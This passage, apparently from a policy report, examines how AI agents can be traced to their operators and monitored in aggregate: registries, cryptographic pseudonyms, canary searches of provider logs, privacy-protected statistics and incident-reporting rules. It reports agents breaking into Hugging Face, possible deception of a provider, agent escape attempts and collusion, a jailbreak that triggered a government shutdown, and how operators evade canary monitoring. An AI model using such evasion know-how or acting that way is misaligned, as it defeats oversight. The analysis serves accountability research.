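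The Fable 5 order may have been a wrongful shutdown. Anthropic says that every model it tested, including much weaker ones, could reproduce the one working exploit in Amazon's report. Officials also suspected that a Chinese-linked group had already used the technique, but Nolan notes that it was unclear what evidence they had. Officials disagreed on what would end the suspension, which makes it hard for a company to correct the problem quickly. One told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences, while David Sacks, the White House AI adviser, said that Anthropic needed to fix the jailbreak.

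### A single point of failure

An issuer that can cancel a million agents' credentials in five minutes can also cancel them by mistake, and anyone who steals its signing keys can cancel them on purpose. Requiring two people to approve any large revocation would prevent some of these failures but add a few minutes' delay. Services could also accept credentials from several issuers, so that one issuer's failure wouldn't stop every agent.

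In June, the government's decision to restrict Fable 5 affected many people beyond Anthropic's direct customers. The web hosting company Netlify reported the next morning that requests to the model through its gateway were failing, according to Pingoru's *AI Gateway* (2026). A British member of parliament said that hospitals in his country had been using the model. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the government to lift the restrictions, and Dawn reports that they included staff of Nvidia and Adobe. Anthropic's other models remained available, so customers could switch to a weaker one. If all agents relied on the same identity issuer and it failed, they would have no such alternative.

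### Abuse of the switch

Whoever controls a fast switch can use it against an opponent. The Trump administration was already in a dispute with Anthropic, which it had designated a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to let the military use its models for all lawful purposes. Sacks denied that the order was connected to the dispute and said Anthropic had refused to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model. The source familiar with Anthropic said the company had received no earlier notice of a national security threat. Dean Ball, who had briefly served in the administration, said he couldn't tell whether the order was an attack on Anthropic or reflected extreme concern for national security.

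The legal basis was also uncertain. Export control experts told Reuters that the rules don't cover remote access to a model, which is how customers use Claude. Lawfare called the legal framework at least plausible on its face, but described the practical effect as a "global kill switch".

Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wants the law to set out a process that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts. Such a law could let officials act at once, provided each order states its reasons and lapses after 72 hours unless an independent reviewer renews it. Under that rule, the government would have had to defend its order by the evening of 15 June, when its officials were still negotiating with Anthropic.

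## Pseudonyms that can be opened, and tracing on request

A provider can often stop an agent without knowing its operator's name, but a victim who wants to sue needs a named defendant. An openable pseudonym, one of the higher levels of identity resolution, is meant to serve both purposes. Its safety depends on who can recover the operator's name and what can make them do so.

### A separate pseudonym for each business

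The August 2026 workshop that Hadfield and colleagues describe based its design on "pairwise pseudonymous identifiers". In identity systems, "pairwise" normally means that each pseudonym belongs to one pair, in this case an agent and a business it visits. If Dana's agent visits a dealer and a parts supplier, each sees a different string, so they can't match their records by comparing pseudonyms. The scheme would work roughly like this:

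1. The agent registers with a third-party registry, which records Dana as its principal.
2. The registry issues one pseudonym for the agent to show the dealer and another for the supplier.
3. The dealer decides how much to check. It can ignore the pseudonym, confirm with the registry that it exists, or ask for particular facts about the agent.
4. If the agent causes harm, the registry looks up the pseudonym and finds Dana.

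The facts in step 3 come from an "agent profile" that the agent registers in advance. The profile could list the agent's underlying model, its provider, the tests it has undergone, what it is allowed to do and who gave it that permission. An agent trying to transfer a large sum might have to prove its authority or reveal its principal.

Hadfield and colleagues describe two different rules for who may open a pseudonym. They compare it to a licence plate and say that businesses and third parties could trace an agent by sending the registry a request "as necessary". Later they suggest that a neutral third party could hold the sensitive data in escrow and release it only under due process, after an agent has caused harm. A working registry would have to choose between these rules. The first might let a curious competitor find out who sent an agent, and the second would make a defrauded business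 wait for a legal process.

A thief who copied the registry's database would get the names, pseudonyms and profiles. With logs from a few businesses, the thief could reconstruct what each person's agents had done there. Hadfield and colleagues acknowledge that central registries may expose sensitive information and would limit how much data those registries collect. Escrow would help if different organizations held the names and the pseudonyms, because the thief would have to break into both.

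Even without a breach, if the registry issues a new pseudonym for every business an agent visits, it builds up a list of those visits, perhaps including a clinic or a divorce lawyer. The agent could avoid this by generating its own pseudonyms and proving that they are valid, using the cryptographic methods described below.

A government would need to compel only one registry to expose an owner. Several competing registries would limit how many owners a single order could expose, but wouldn't protect any particular owner. The proposal also doesn't stop people from using fronts. The profile includes a field for the person the agent ultimately acts for, but if somebody pays Dana to register their agent, she will enter her own name.

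Separate pseudonyms also make it harder to notice a pattern of small offences. In the earlier example, ten services caught an agent by pooling their counts under one identifier. Under this scheme each service sees a different pseudonym, so the registry would have to pool the counts. Each service would report suspicious pseudonyms to the registry, which would add up the reports for each agent and warn each service, identifying the agent by the pseudonym that service knows. That would restore the warning but also give the registry a record of every reported suspicion.

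### Two agencies that each hold half the answer

The Chinese system that He and colleagues helped build divides the same knowledge between two government bodies. The Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police, knows who people are. The State Information Center (SIC), an institution attached to the national planning agency, knows which agents belong to the same person. An individual links an agent to their identity as follows:

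1. The owner opens SIC's application, which redirects them to the ministry's identity service. The service checks their identity, including their face.
2. The ministry tells SIC that the person is real and gives it a reference number. The number stays the same for this person at SIC, but any other organisation would get a different one. SIC doesn't learn the person's name.
3. The owner installs SIC's connecting software. The agent creates a pair of cryptographic keys and registers the public one with SIC.
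4. SIC issues a credential confirming that the agent has a verified owner. The credential contains neither the name nor the reference number.

This system is also "pairwise", but the pair is the person and SIC, not the agent and a business. The agent shows the same public identifier to everyone, so businesses can link its visits, which the workshop's scheme would prevent.

To trace an agent, a legal authority first compels SIC to hand over the reference number, then compels the ministry to match the number to a name. SIC never learns the name, the ministry never learns which agent was involved, and nobody notifies the owner.

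A breach at one agency is much less damaging than a breach at a single registry would be. A thief who copied SIC's records would see which agents shared an owner but not the owner's name, and a thief who copied the ministry's would see names but no agents. Anyone who obtained both sets could join them using the reference numbers.

Both agencies belong to one state, which is the scheme's weak point. According to He and colleagues, a government able to compel both can identify any registered owner, and could do so in bulk if the law allowed. No technical control blocks an improper request that comes with the right paperwork. Each agency can log its own step, but nobody can currently combine the two logs to check whether a trace was justified, because a body that could do so could also identify owners. He and colleagues recommend an independent oversight body, published counts of traces and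 periodic review of the tracing power.

The state can also cut off all of a person's agents without learning who the person is. SIC acts on formal requests from authorised agencies, but He and colleagues haven't settled which agencies qualify or how an owner could appeal. Registration is voluntary under current law, although an owner will have less choice as more services require it.

The paper concludes that the design is defensible only where courts restrain the tracing authority in practice, and it declines to judge whether China's courts do. This concession is notable because the lead author runs a company with a stake in the joint venture that operates the system.

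If the registered owner is a front, tracing leads to the wrong person whether it takes one order or two. SIC can see how many agents share a reference number, which gives it one way to spot fronts. If one person has linked 3,000 agents, somebody could ask why. The shared number also lets SIC build a profile of everything a person's agents are registered to do, which He and colleagues consider a privacy drawback. Giving each agent its own reference number would prevent this profiling, but SIC could then no longer see that one person had linked 3,000 agents.

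It is unclear whether the system launched in the third quarter of 2026 as planned. China has introduced other agent identifiers that are easy to confuse with it. Lin and Zhang (2026), in *China unveils first national standard system for AI agent interconnection*, report that a conference in Beijing issued more than 2,000 identity codes to agents in key industries. The newspaper Securities Times (证券时报), in *中国信通院智能体标识与身份网络面向社会开放接入*, reports that the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology has opened an agent identity network to the public. Both appear to be separate schemes, so neither is evidence that the system launched.

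### Anonymous credentials and shared keys

An ordinary signed credential can undermine a pseudonym. In the formats planned for the EU's digital identity wallet, a credential carries the same issuer signature each time the holder presents it, as He and colleagues point out. An issuer that sees the signature again can link the transaction to the holder, although EU law forbids such tracking without the holder's consent.

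An anonymous credential avoids this because the agent proves mathematically that it has a valid signature without showing it. The proof looks different every time, so two visits appear unrelated. The dealer learns only that a verified person is behind the agent. By itself, such a credential could keep out agents with no registered owner, but nobody could use it to trace an agent to its owner.

To make the credential openable, the agent also attaches its owner's encrypted name and a proof that the name matches the credential. The dealer stores the encrypted name but can't read it; only someone with the right decryption key can. He and colleagues trace anonymous credentials with this option to a 2001 scheme by the cryptographers Jan Camenisch and Anna Lysyanskaya, who noted that several parties could share the opener's role so users needn't trust just one.

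Secret sharing is a standard way to divide a key. Suppose the key is the number 7, and any two of three holders should be able to recover it. The designer picks a random straight line that crosses the vertical axis at 7, such as

$$f(x) = 7 + 3x$$

and gives the holders the values $f(1) = 10$, $f(2) = 13$ and $f(3) = 16$. Any two of these points determine the line, and therefore the key. A single point is no help, because lines through it can cross the axis anywhere. If recovery should take three holders, the designer uses a parabola. Real schemes use enormous numbers and a form of arithmetic in which they wrap around, and the holders can decrypt one name together without ever assembling the key.

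Requiring more holders makes abuse harder, but it can also obstruct lawful traces. Suppose an attacker has an independent 10% chance of breaking into each holder, and each holder has a 10% chance of being unavailable when a court needs it:

| Arrangement | Chance that the attacker can open pseudonyms | Chance that a lawful trace fails at first |
|---|---|---|
| One registry | 10% | 10% |
| Two agencies, both required | 1% | 19% |
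| Any three of five key-holders | 0.9% | 0.9% |

With five holders, two can fail without stopping a trace, and an attacker who breaks into two still learns nothing. The advantage shrinks if all five run the same faulty software, because the break-ins are then not independent. A successful attack would also be worse than one on a registry in one respect, because the key would open every encrypted name that businesses had stored, including old ones. A registry can delete old records to limit what an attacker could get.

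He and colleagues accept that shared keys resist abuse better than their own system does, because nobody can open a pseudonym without enough of the key-holders. They chose the two-agency design because the ministry's identity service already worked that way, and a shared key would have required rebuilding it. They add that managing and replacing keys across many institutions is hard on a national scale, and that the state would probably appoint the key-holders anyway.

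If all five holders are in one country, a government that can compel three of them can open any pseudonym. Spreading them across several countries, with no more than two in each, would prevent this, but every lawful trace would then need foreign help, which might not come. He and colleagues argue that countries with strong courts must refuse requests from countries without them unless the requests meet equivalent standards of due process.

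Cryptography doesn't solve the problem of fronts either. It can prove that the issuer gave the credential to a real person, but not that this person controls the agent.

### Searching providers' logs for planted content

All three designs fail if the owner never registered the agent. Chocron, Gressel and colleagues (2026), in *Who Owns This Agent?*, propose a search that needs no identifier. An agent that uses a hosted model sends the provider much of what it reads. If investigators place distinctive content, called a "canary", where the agent will read it, the canary should appear in the provider's logs, linked to a customer's account.

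Suppose an agent is sending a pensioner fraudulent messages. The search would go as follows:

1. The pensioner reports the messages to an authority, such as the police or the messaging company's abuse team.
2. The authority takes over the conversation, sends a reply containing an unusual reference code, and notes the time.
3. It gives the code and a narrow time window to each participating provider.
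4. Each provider searches the sessions that were active in that window and ranks any matches. It can warn or suspend the account itself, or pass the result to the authority, which can seek the customer's details through the courts.

The authority doesn't see other customers' sessions. In tests where the operator didn't try to evade the search, the search found every code planted in a conversation or a hacking exercise. Codes on web pages sometimes disappeared when software condensed a page before the model read it, but the best-placed ones still reached the model more than 60% of the time.

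A victim may not have to plant anything, because any long passage will do if the agent's session was the only one in the window that contained it. The dealer in the earlier example could supply a few lines of the stolen customer file, which might be enough to find Dana's account. This would work only if the sub-agent had passed those lines to the model, not if it had just downloaded the file.

Codes aren't reliable against an operator who expects them. For such cases, the authority plants properties of meaning or style, such as a caller's mood and topic, or a web page's purpose and layout. Each property is common, so a single one identifies nobody. The authority therefore picks a secret combination from a list of around 30, and the provider's software looks for sessions that contain enough of them. Chocron and colleagues tested this with five planted properties:

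| Setting | Properties needed for a match | Marked sessions found | Unmarked sessions wrongly matched | Marked sessions found when an informed operator tried to evade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 4 of 5 | 96.9% | 10.6% | 93.9% |
| Conversations | 3 of 5 | 96.4% | 1.5% | 19.2% |
| Hacking exercises | 4 of 5 | 96.4% | 3.6% | 71.4% |

The informed operator knew the whole list of properties but not which five the authority had chosen. The sharp fall for conversations matters because fraud and harassment mostly happen in conversations. Planting more properties helps. In a separate test with nine per conversation, evasion reduced the share of marked conversations found from 100% to 84.7%. However, a search loose enough to find every marked conversation may also produce more false matches.

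Evasion also made the agents worse at their work. In separate runs of the hacking exercises with six planted properties, agents solved 39% of the challenges normally and 17% when their operator was evading the search. With seven properties, they solved 31% and 9%. This loss matters to an operator who needs a capable agent, but may not matter to one who sends simple scam messages.

These results come from artificial conditions, including conversations written by a small AI model. The marked web pages and hacking sessions were longer than the unmarked ones, which gave the software more text to work with and may have inflated its success rate. The false-match rate for hacking is based on only 150 sessions, so one more false match would raise it by about 0.7 percentage points, and the true rate could plausibly be half or twice the published one.

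### How many innocent sessions would match

A low false-match rate still produces a long list when a provider is busy. If 100,000 conversations are in progress during the time window, 1.5% of them, or 1,500, will match by chance. At most one conversation on the list belongs to the agent the authority is looking for. The list would contain 10,600 false matches at the rate for web pages and 3,600 at the rate for hacking. If the authority doesn't know which provider to ask and sends the request to 20 of similar size, it could get 30,000 false matches from conversations alone.

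A stricter test shortens the list but misses more agents. With nine planted properties, six of which had to match, the software found 79% of marked conversations and wrongly matched 0.2% of the others. At that rate, 100,000 unmarked conversations would produce 200 false matches.

Repeating the search with a new secret combination could work better, provided the agent keeps talking. If the matches are independent and the same accounts stay active, the number of innocent accounts that match by chance in all three of three searches is

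$$100{,}000 \times 0.015^3 \approx 0.3$$

The right account would match all three times with probability $0.964^3 \approx 0.90$. In practice, some customers' conversations will naturally resemble the planted content repeatedly, so more than 0.3 innocent accounts would probably remain. Against the informed operator, the chance of three matches falls to $0.192^3$, or less than 1%.

A match therefore justifies a closer look at an account, but suspending everyone on the list would be indefensible. Even a closer look may require the provider's staff to read innocent customers' conversations. Chocron and colleagues recommend reviewing results before acting on them and choosing a threshold to suit the consequences of a mistake. Reference codes largely avoid false matches, since a long random code is very unlikely to appear in anyone else's session. This makes the search far more precise for accidents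 and hijacked agents, whose operators aren't hiding.

### What the search depends on

The method does not cover agents whose operators run the model on their own machines, because no provider sees what those agents read. It therefore covers open-weight models only when another company hosts them.

Tracing on request also depends on the provider keeping logs linked to accounts. If a service stores no conversations, it has nothing to search. If it deletes them after 72 hours, the authority must send its request within 72 hours of the agent reading the content. Searching for properties of meaning also requires the provider to keep the text, or a record of the model's internal calculations, for a short time. Requiring providers to keep more would affect every customer, including the vast majority whom nobody will ever need to trace.

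The authority also has to reach the agent. If the agent accepts messages, the authority can reply to it. Otherwise, the authority has to predict which page or computer the agent will visit next and plant the content there. If the agent has already finished its work, the authority has to rely on something distinctive that the agent read earlier.

Once providers can search this way, a government might use the searches for other purposes, such as finding out whose agents had read a banned newspaper article. Any distinctive paragraph in the article would serve as the canary. Chocron and colleagues propose that providers accept only authenticated requests with a legitimate basis, limit their number and record them for audit. Those rules restrain an ordinary police force, but they would do little against a state that can order providers to ignore them. Anyone who stole the providers' logs would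 also learn what customers had asked and what their agents had read, which is usually more revealing than a name in a registry.

A match leads to an account, but criminals have opened accounts in false names and used stolen keys, so the search can identify a front as easily as the other designs can. The provider can still suspend the account and examine its other activity, which may contain clues to who is actually using it.

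### How the four designs compare

The table compares the designs. The entries on speed are inferred from the steps involved, not from measured traces.

| Design | What a trace reaches | Speed | How easily businesses can link an agent's visits | Whom owners have to trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One registry, separate pseudonyms | The registered owner | One request or court order | Hard by pseudonym alone | The registry |
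| Two agencies | The registered owner | Two orders, one after the other | Easy, because the agent's identifier is public | The state that controls both agencies |
| Anonymous credential with shared key | The registered owner | As fast as enough key-holders respond | Hard by credential alone | The issuer to check identities properly, and enough key-holders to refuse improper requests |
| Canary search | A provider's account | After the agent reads the content, one search per provider | No easier than today | Providers to protect their logs, and authorities not to misuse the search |

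If each court order takes two days, the registry can name the owner in two days. The Chinese system takes four days because the ministry can't act until SIC has supplied the reference number. Five key-holders could receive their orders on the same day, and the trace would finish when the third responded. A canary search might be faster than any of these if the provider can act on an authority's request without a court order, but that is partly because it identifies only the account. Getting the customer's name may still take an order to the provider.

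The methods of hiding links between visits all depend on nothing else revealing that the same agent made them. If Dana's agent pays two businesses with the same card, they can connect the visits whatever pseudonyms it uses.

The Chinese design strongly protects an owner who mainly fears companies, because no business can obtain the owner's name. An owner who fears the government would be better protected by key-holders in several countries, or by a provider that keeps no logs, but these choices also make lawful tracing slower or impossible.

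The registration schemes and the canary search cover different agents. Investigators can trace a registered agent through its pseudonym even when it runs on its owner's machine and no provider has logs to search. An unregistered agent has no pseudonym to open, but if it uses a hosted model, a canary can still lead them to its account. If an agent is both unregistered and self-hosted, investigators have to rely on network addresses, payments and whatever the agent leaves on its victims' machines.

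## Aggregate visibility without individual tracing

Canary searches and openable pseudonyms help an investigator find out who is behind one agent. A government that wants to know whether hospitals are coming to depend on agents doesn't need anyone's name. It could use aggregate telemetry, meaning statistics about many agents' activity that don't identify individual operators, and intrude much less on privacy.

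### What governments might need to count

To anticipate large-scale harm, a government would want to know how many agents are running, which sectors they work in, how much they do without human approval, and how often they fail. If most of a country's water companies run agents on the same model, a flaw in that model is a national problem. If the share of agents that can spend money without approval doubles in six months, banks may need new rules sooner than planned.

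*The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop, 2024) lists figures that governments could request from AI companies. These include total use, use by sector and region, how many applications give a model tools such as a web browser, and how many accounts a company has closed for misuse. Payment companies in Britain set a precedent by giving aggregated data to the Office for National Statistics. But AI companies may resist publishing figures by sector, which could reveal gaps in the market to competitors.

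None of these figures would tell the dealer in the earlier example who took his customer file.

A useful report would count both operators and agent instances. One operator who starts 1,200 agents for an afternoon adds as many instances as 1,200 operators with one agent each, but the risks are very different.

### How a provider turns conversations into statistics

Providers hold most of the raw material for such statistics. Anthropic built an early system for summarising it, which Tamkin, McCain and colleagues describe in *Clio* (2024). It works in stages:

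1. A model reads each conversation and answers set questions about it, such as what task the user wanted done, leaving out private details.
2. Software groups conversations with similar answers into clusters.
3. The system discards any cluster with too few conversations or too few separate accounts.
4. A model writes a title and summary for each remaining cluster.
5. Another model reads the summaries and removes any cluster that still contains private information.

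Analysts see the summaries and counts but not the conversations. Processing 100,000 conversations cost about $49. In a test on almost 20,000 artificial conversations with known topics, Clio identified the right category 94% of the time, compared with 5% for random guessing.

Anthropic now calls the system Anthropic Insights and uses it more widely. The 2024 study left out business customers and the API, through which other companies' software uses the model, so it missed many agents. By February 2026, Anthropic was also analysing what agents did through the API. For its June 2026 Economic Index report, Anthropic (2026) replaced week-long samples with continuous daily sampling. In the new data, tax questions were eight times as common on 14 April, the day before the US filing deadline, as on an average day in May. A sudden change in what agents are doing might be just as clear in such data.

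### Protecting operators in a published total

Removing names and small clusters doesn't guarantee privacy. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) gives the example of a report on 100 conversations, where 70% showed low frustration and 29% showed medium. The report hides the "high" category because it is too small, but a reader can work out that it contains one conversation.

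A deliberate attack can reveal more. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) tested a local copy of Clio on artificial medical chats mixed with real public conversations. They found that an outsider who planted conversations in the data and knew a person's age, gender and one symptom could extract the medical history from up to 65% of the targeted chats.

Anthropic considers such an attack possible but impractical, partly because the company reveals the sampling period only after a study ends. It also had privacy specialists at Imperial College London spend two weeks trying to identify users from published results, and they couldn't. Annamalai and colleagues object that this audit didn't cover attackers who plant conversations. If governments required a report every quarter, Anthropic's defence would be weaker, because attackers would know the sampling period in advance.

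Differential privacy is a mathematical guarantee that doesn't depend on predicting an attacker's methods. Take two datasets, $D$ and $D'$, that are identical except that one operator's records are missing from one of them. A publishing method $M$ satisfies differential privacy at level $\varepsilon$ if, for every such pair and every set of possible results $S$,

$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon} \Pr[M(D') \in S]$$

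When $\varepsilon$ is small, any published result is almost equally likely whether or not the operator is in the data. At $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the two probabilities differ by a factor of at most 1.105.

Suppose a provider wants to publish the number of operators whose agents control industrial equipment. Each operator adds at most one to the count. Before publishing, the provider adds a random number from a Laplace distribution, which is centred on zero and makes large values rare. For $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the standard deviation of this noise is

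$$\frac{\sqrt{2}}{0.1} \approx 14$$

If the true count rises from 40,000 to 50,000, the increase is about 700 times the standard deviation, so it would be obvious. One more operator changes the count by only a fourteenth of the standard deviation. Someone who thought a particular company was 50% likely to be in the count could become at most 52.5% sure after seeing the published number.

The protection weakens as a provider publishes more counts about the same operators. Twelve monthly counts at $\varepsilon = 0.1$ have a combined $\varepsilon$ of up to 1.2, which could raise that 50% to 77%. To keep the combined $\varepsilon$ at 0.1 for the year, the provider would have to increase the standard deviation of the noise in each count to about 170, but a shift of 10,000 would still be obvious.

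Tamkin and colleagues explain that Clio doesn't use differential privacy because it is hard to apply to detailed written descriptions. Google researchers have since found a way to do it. *Urania* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) adds noise when grouping conversations and choosing each group's keywords, and a model then writes the summary from the keywords. In *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (2026), Google used this method to study requests for AI-generated images.

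*SHIP* (2026), which presents a newer method with the same kind of guarantee, notes that existing methods mostly publish each attribute separately. With separate counts, a government could learn how many agents work in hospitals and how many act without approval, but not how many do both, which is probably the figure it needs.

### Adding up several companies' figures

A national total requires figures from competing companies, which may not want to reveal their own. Secure aggregation lets them publish the sum without disclosing the parts. Suppose companies A, B and C have 40,000, 25,000 and 10,000 operators. Each pair agrees on a secret random number, which one company adds to its figure and the other subtracts:

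| Company | True count | Secret numbers added or subtracted | Figure submitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40,000 | +7,312 (with B), +2,950 (with C) | 50,262 |
| B | 25,000 | −7,312 (with A), +5,104 (with C) | 22,792 |
| C | 10,000 | −2,950 (with A), −5,104 (with B) | 1,946 |
| Total | 75,000 | 0 | 75,000 |

The secret numbers cancel out, so the total is correct. Real schemes use the same wrap-around arithmetic as shared keys, so a submitted figure reveals nothing by itself. The companies would still need to add noise to the total to protect individual operators.

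An operator who uses all three companies is counted three times in the total. To remove duplicates, the companies would need a way to recognise when they share an operator, such as a shared pseudonym. Financial regulators have a similar problem with traders who use several brokers. Chan and colleagues note that the US commodities regulator collects identifying information about traders above a certain size to combine their accounts. An accurate total may therefore require some identification of operators, even if none of it appears in the total.

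### What providers have published about agents

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used data from Claude Code and a model's assessments of 998,481 randomly chosen tool calls (single actions, such as running code or sending an email) that agents made through the API. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covered about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. A model assessed each session from its transcript, and the researchers compared some of these assessments with automatic records of, for example, whether any code had changed.

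These studies answer a government's questions only in part:

| Question | Finding | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| How many agents? | No figure | Anthropic can't reliably tell which API requests belong to the same agent session |
| Which sectors? | Software engineering accounts for nearly 50% of tool calls, and no other sector for more than a few per cent | Agents that make many calls count for more than agents that make few |
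| How much autonomy? | A person appears to be involved in 73% of tool calls | Customers may review an agent's work where Anthropic can't see it |
| How often do they fail? | Coding sessions fall short of even partial success 23% of the time for novices and 8–9% for users with intermediate or greater expertise | The figures cover only interactive sessions and don't measure harm to other people |

Some of the detailed figures are less reassuring than the averages. People were involved in 87% of tool calls for the simplest tasks but only 67% for highly complex ones. In Claude Code, the longest stretches of uninterrupted work (the 99.9th percentile) grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes in about three months, although the median stayed around 45 seconds.

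Small percentages are especially sensitive to the model's mistakes. Anthropic reports that 0.8% of actions appeared irreversible, or about 8,000 in the sample. If the model wrongly labelled only 0.5% of reversible actions as irreversible, more than half of those 8,000 would be errors.

A survey of 306 practitioners by Pan and colleagues had similar results without relying on a provider's data. It found that 68% of agents in commercial use take at most ten steps before a person has to intervene, as cited in *The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities* (2026). The two methods provide consistent evidence of how closely people supervised most agents up to early 2026, but little evidence about the few agents that nobody was supervising.

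### Trends, shared faults and lone attackers

Aggregates are most useful against accidents, because the same fault can affect thousands of operators who don't know about each other. Suppose that after an update to a popular model, agents delete files without permission in 0.3% of their actions, up from 0.1%. Each operator may see one odd deletion and blame their own instructions. With ten million actions a day, the update would cause 20,000 extra deletions, and the provider would see the increase in its totals within a day.

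The noise that keeps a published count from revealing an innocent operator hides a terrorist equally well. Suppose an analyst has a test that raises an alarm 5% of the time when a particular operator is absent from the data. If the count satisfies differential privacy at $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the test can raise an alarm at most about 5.5% of the time when that operator is present. A cleverer test wouldn't help, because the guarantee covers every test anyone could run on the published count.

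Adding noise to a count can hide even a swarm of agents. The 1,200 agents in OpenAI's July test had one operator, so they would add only one to a count of operators. If the provider counted agents instead and let each operator add up to 1,200, it would have to use 1,200 times as much noise. The noise would then have a standard deviation of about 17,000, so the count would not reveal the swarm.

Minimum cluster sizes have a similar effect. Anthropic acknowledges that its analysis leaves out tasks that only a few customers perform, and a person designing a pathogen is likely to be one of very few. A hundred operators working together on the same kind of attack would be easier to detect because they would shift a noisy count by about seven standard deviations.

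Even when a dangerous activity is common enough to appear in aggregate data, a government that sees only the total may not be able to tell whether the threat is real. The riskiest group of actions in Anthropic's study involved agents building software features that looked ordinary but were designed to steal access keys. Anthropic believes many of these were security tests but couldn't confirm this from the data.

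Provider statistics also exclude self-hosted agents. Stein and colleagues expect data on these agents to be hard to collect at scale because many small hosts would run them instead of a few large ones.

### Can providers act on individuals and publish only totals?

A provider can examine individual accounts even if the public sees only totals, as it does when it investigates state-linked hackers. Anthropic used Clio to find and ban a network of automated accounts that were producing spam for search engines. No single conversation had revealed the network. A government that saw only totals might learn that a provider had banned 400 accounts without learning whose they were.

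That arrangement works well when the provider notices the misuse and wants to stop it. It works badly when the provider is also the operator, as OpenAI was in July, because the company would be policing and reporting on itself. It also fails if an attacker splits the work among several providers so that none of them sees anything suspicious.

Totals don't show how well the provider catches misuse, either. Suppose 1,000 customers misuse a provider's agents in one year and it catches and bans 500 of them. The next year 2,000 do, and it bans 400. The number of bans falls by 20% while misuse doubles. Stein and colleagues warn that a duty to report misuse could give companies a reason to detect less of it.

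Harmless test attacks could measure how often attribution works. If the provider published the share of them it caught, readers could also estimate total misuse. For example, if it caught 50 of 100 test accounts and 500 real misusers in the first year, then 20 of 100 test accounts and 400 real misusers in the second, readers could estimate that the number of customers misusing the service had risen from about 1,000 to 2,000. The estimate would be too low if real attackers hid better than the testers.

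### Deployment cards and SAFE

The August 2026 workshop that designed a registry for agents also proposed "model deployment cards", regular reports on how a company's models behave after release. Hadfield and colleagues write that the cards would cover use by customers and by the company itself. The figures on customers could include misuse, successful jailbreaks and incidents reported to the police. The internal figures could include agents' attempts to escape, collusion between agents, and the number of employees with access to a model's parameters. Companies would publish the cards voluntarily at first, perhaps every quarter, and could restrict some figures to auditors or regulators.

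The internal figures would be the most valuable part, since outsiders have almost no other way to get them. But quarterly reports are too slow to warn of a fast-moving problem. A card for the quarter ending 30 June could have mentioned the message board that OpenAI staff noticed in May, but the attack on Hugging Face began on 9 July, quite possibly before the company would have finished writing the card.

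Incident reports are faster and more specific. The Open Secure AI Alliance, a coalition of more than 120 organisations including Nvidia and Cisco, has drafted a scheme called the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). According to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents*, members would have to report when an AI system:

- accesses or exploits someone else's system without authorisation
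- breaches confidential information
- keeps probing a real target after its operator suspects that it isn't authorised to

Members would also report some near misses. They would notify affected organisations as soon as possible, send SAFE a confidential report within four business days, publish a preliminary account within 30 days where appropriate, and describe their fixes within 90 days. A company would have to report an incident even if its agent treated the target as simulated.

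If the draft had applied to OpenAI in the Medicare case, and its four-day deadline had started at discovery, a report would have been due on 17 August, 24 days before the company emailed the Australian agency.

SAFE has no legal protection for companies that report incidents, so a member's report could give evidence to people who want to sue it. Government agencies could take part only as observers. Members would preserve records of the identities, permissions and credentials involved in an incident, but the scheme would not need such detailed identity information about ordinary use.

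### Reporting duties in California, New York and the EU

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act already requires developers of the most advanced models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovery, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. From 2027, the office must produce an annual report that combines the incidents and leaves out identifying details. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report such incidents.

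The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk" to report serious incidents without undue delay. Separate articles require companies that supply AI systems for high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants, to monitor them after sale and report serious incidents, but the EU has postponed its main rules for such systems.

These laws would not cover some incidents that SAFE would. California's definition focuses on death, injury and catastrophic risk. The July attack injured nobody, so it would probably qualify only if the agents had deceived OpenAI in a way that showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Under SAFE, it would qualify because the agents broke into Hugging Face. A government that wants to learn from small incidents before a large one happens would do better to combine SAFE's broader definition with a legal duty to report.

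### Who can check a company's figures?

At present, overall patterns in how people use an AI system are visible mostly to the company that runs it. In 2026, Anthropic let research groups at Stanford, Oxford and METR design their own studies, each covering about 250,000 conversations. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) explains that the researchers chose the questions and could publish unwelcome findings, but received only summaries and totals. Anthropic removed or edited between 1.8% and 3.3% of the clusters in each study, including some that described how users got around its safeguards.

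Nobody could read the underlying conversations, so mistakes were hard to catch. A badly worded question can make ordinary behaviour look alarming. Anthropic warns that if researchers ask a model what went wrong in each conversation without letting it answer "nothing", it will find a problem in every one. Anthropic withheld the answers to one of Oxford's questions because it strongly suspected that the wording had produced misleading clusters. The researchers could read and practise on a public collection of chats, but those chats were more casual than typical conversations with Claude.

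Outside researchers can check whether a conclusion follows from the totals, but not whether the totals match the logs. An auditor with confidential access to the logs could check the totals. To test the claim that 0.8% of actions are irreversible, the auditor could read 5,000 randomly chosen tool calls and expect to find about 40 irreversible ones. If the claim were true, the number would usually fall between 28 and 52, so finding 80 would show that something was wrong. The auditor would have to draw the sample from the complete logs, which is impossible for customers whose data the provider doesn't keep.

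The services that agents visit could provide another check. Chan and colleagues suggest using agent identifiers to compile statistics on how much agents operate in high-risk settings. Suppose a provider reports that its agents visited banks 200,000 times in a month, but the banks count 500,000 visits from agents carrying that provider's label. A regulator would know that one of the figures was wrong. The comparison would need only a reliable provider label, not the operators' names. If the provider had submitted its figure through secure aggregation, the regulator would see only the industry's total and couldn't tell which company to question. An auditor would have to check each company's figure before the company masked it.
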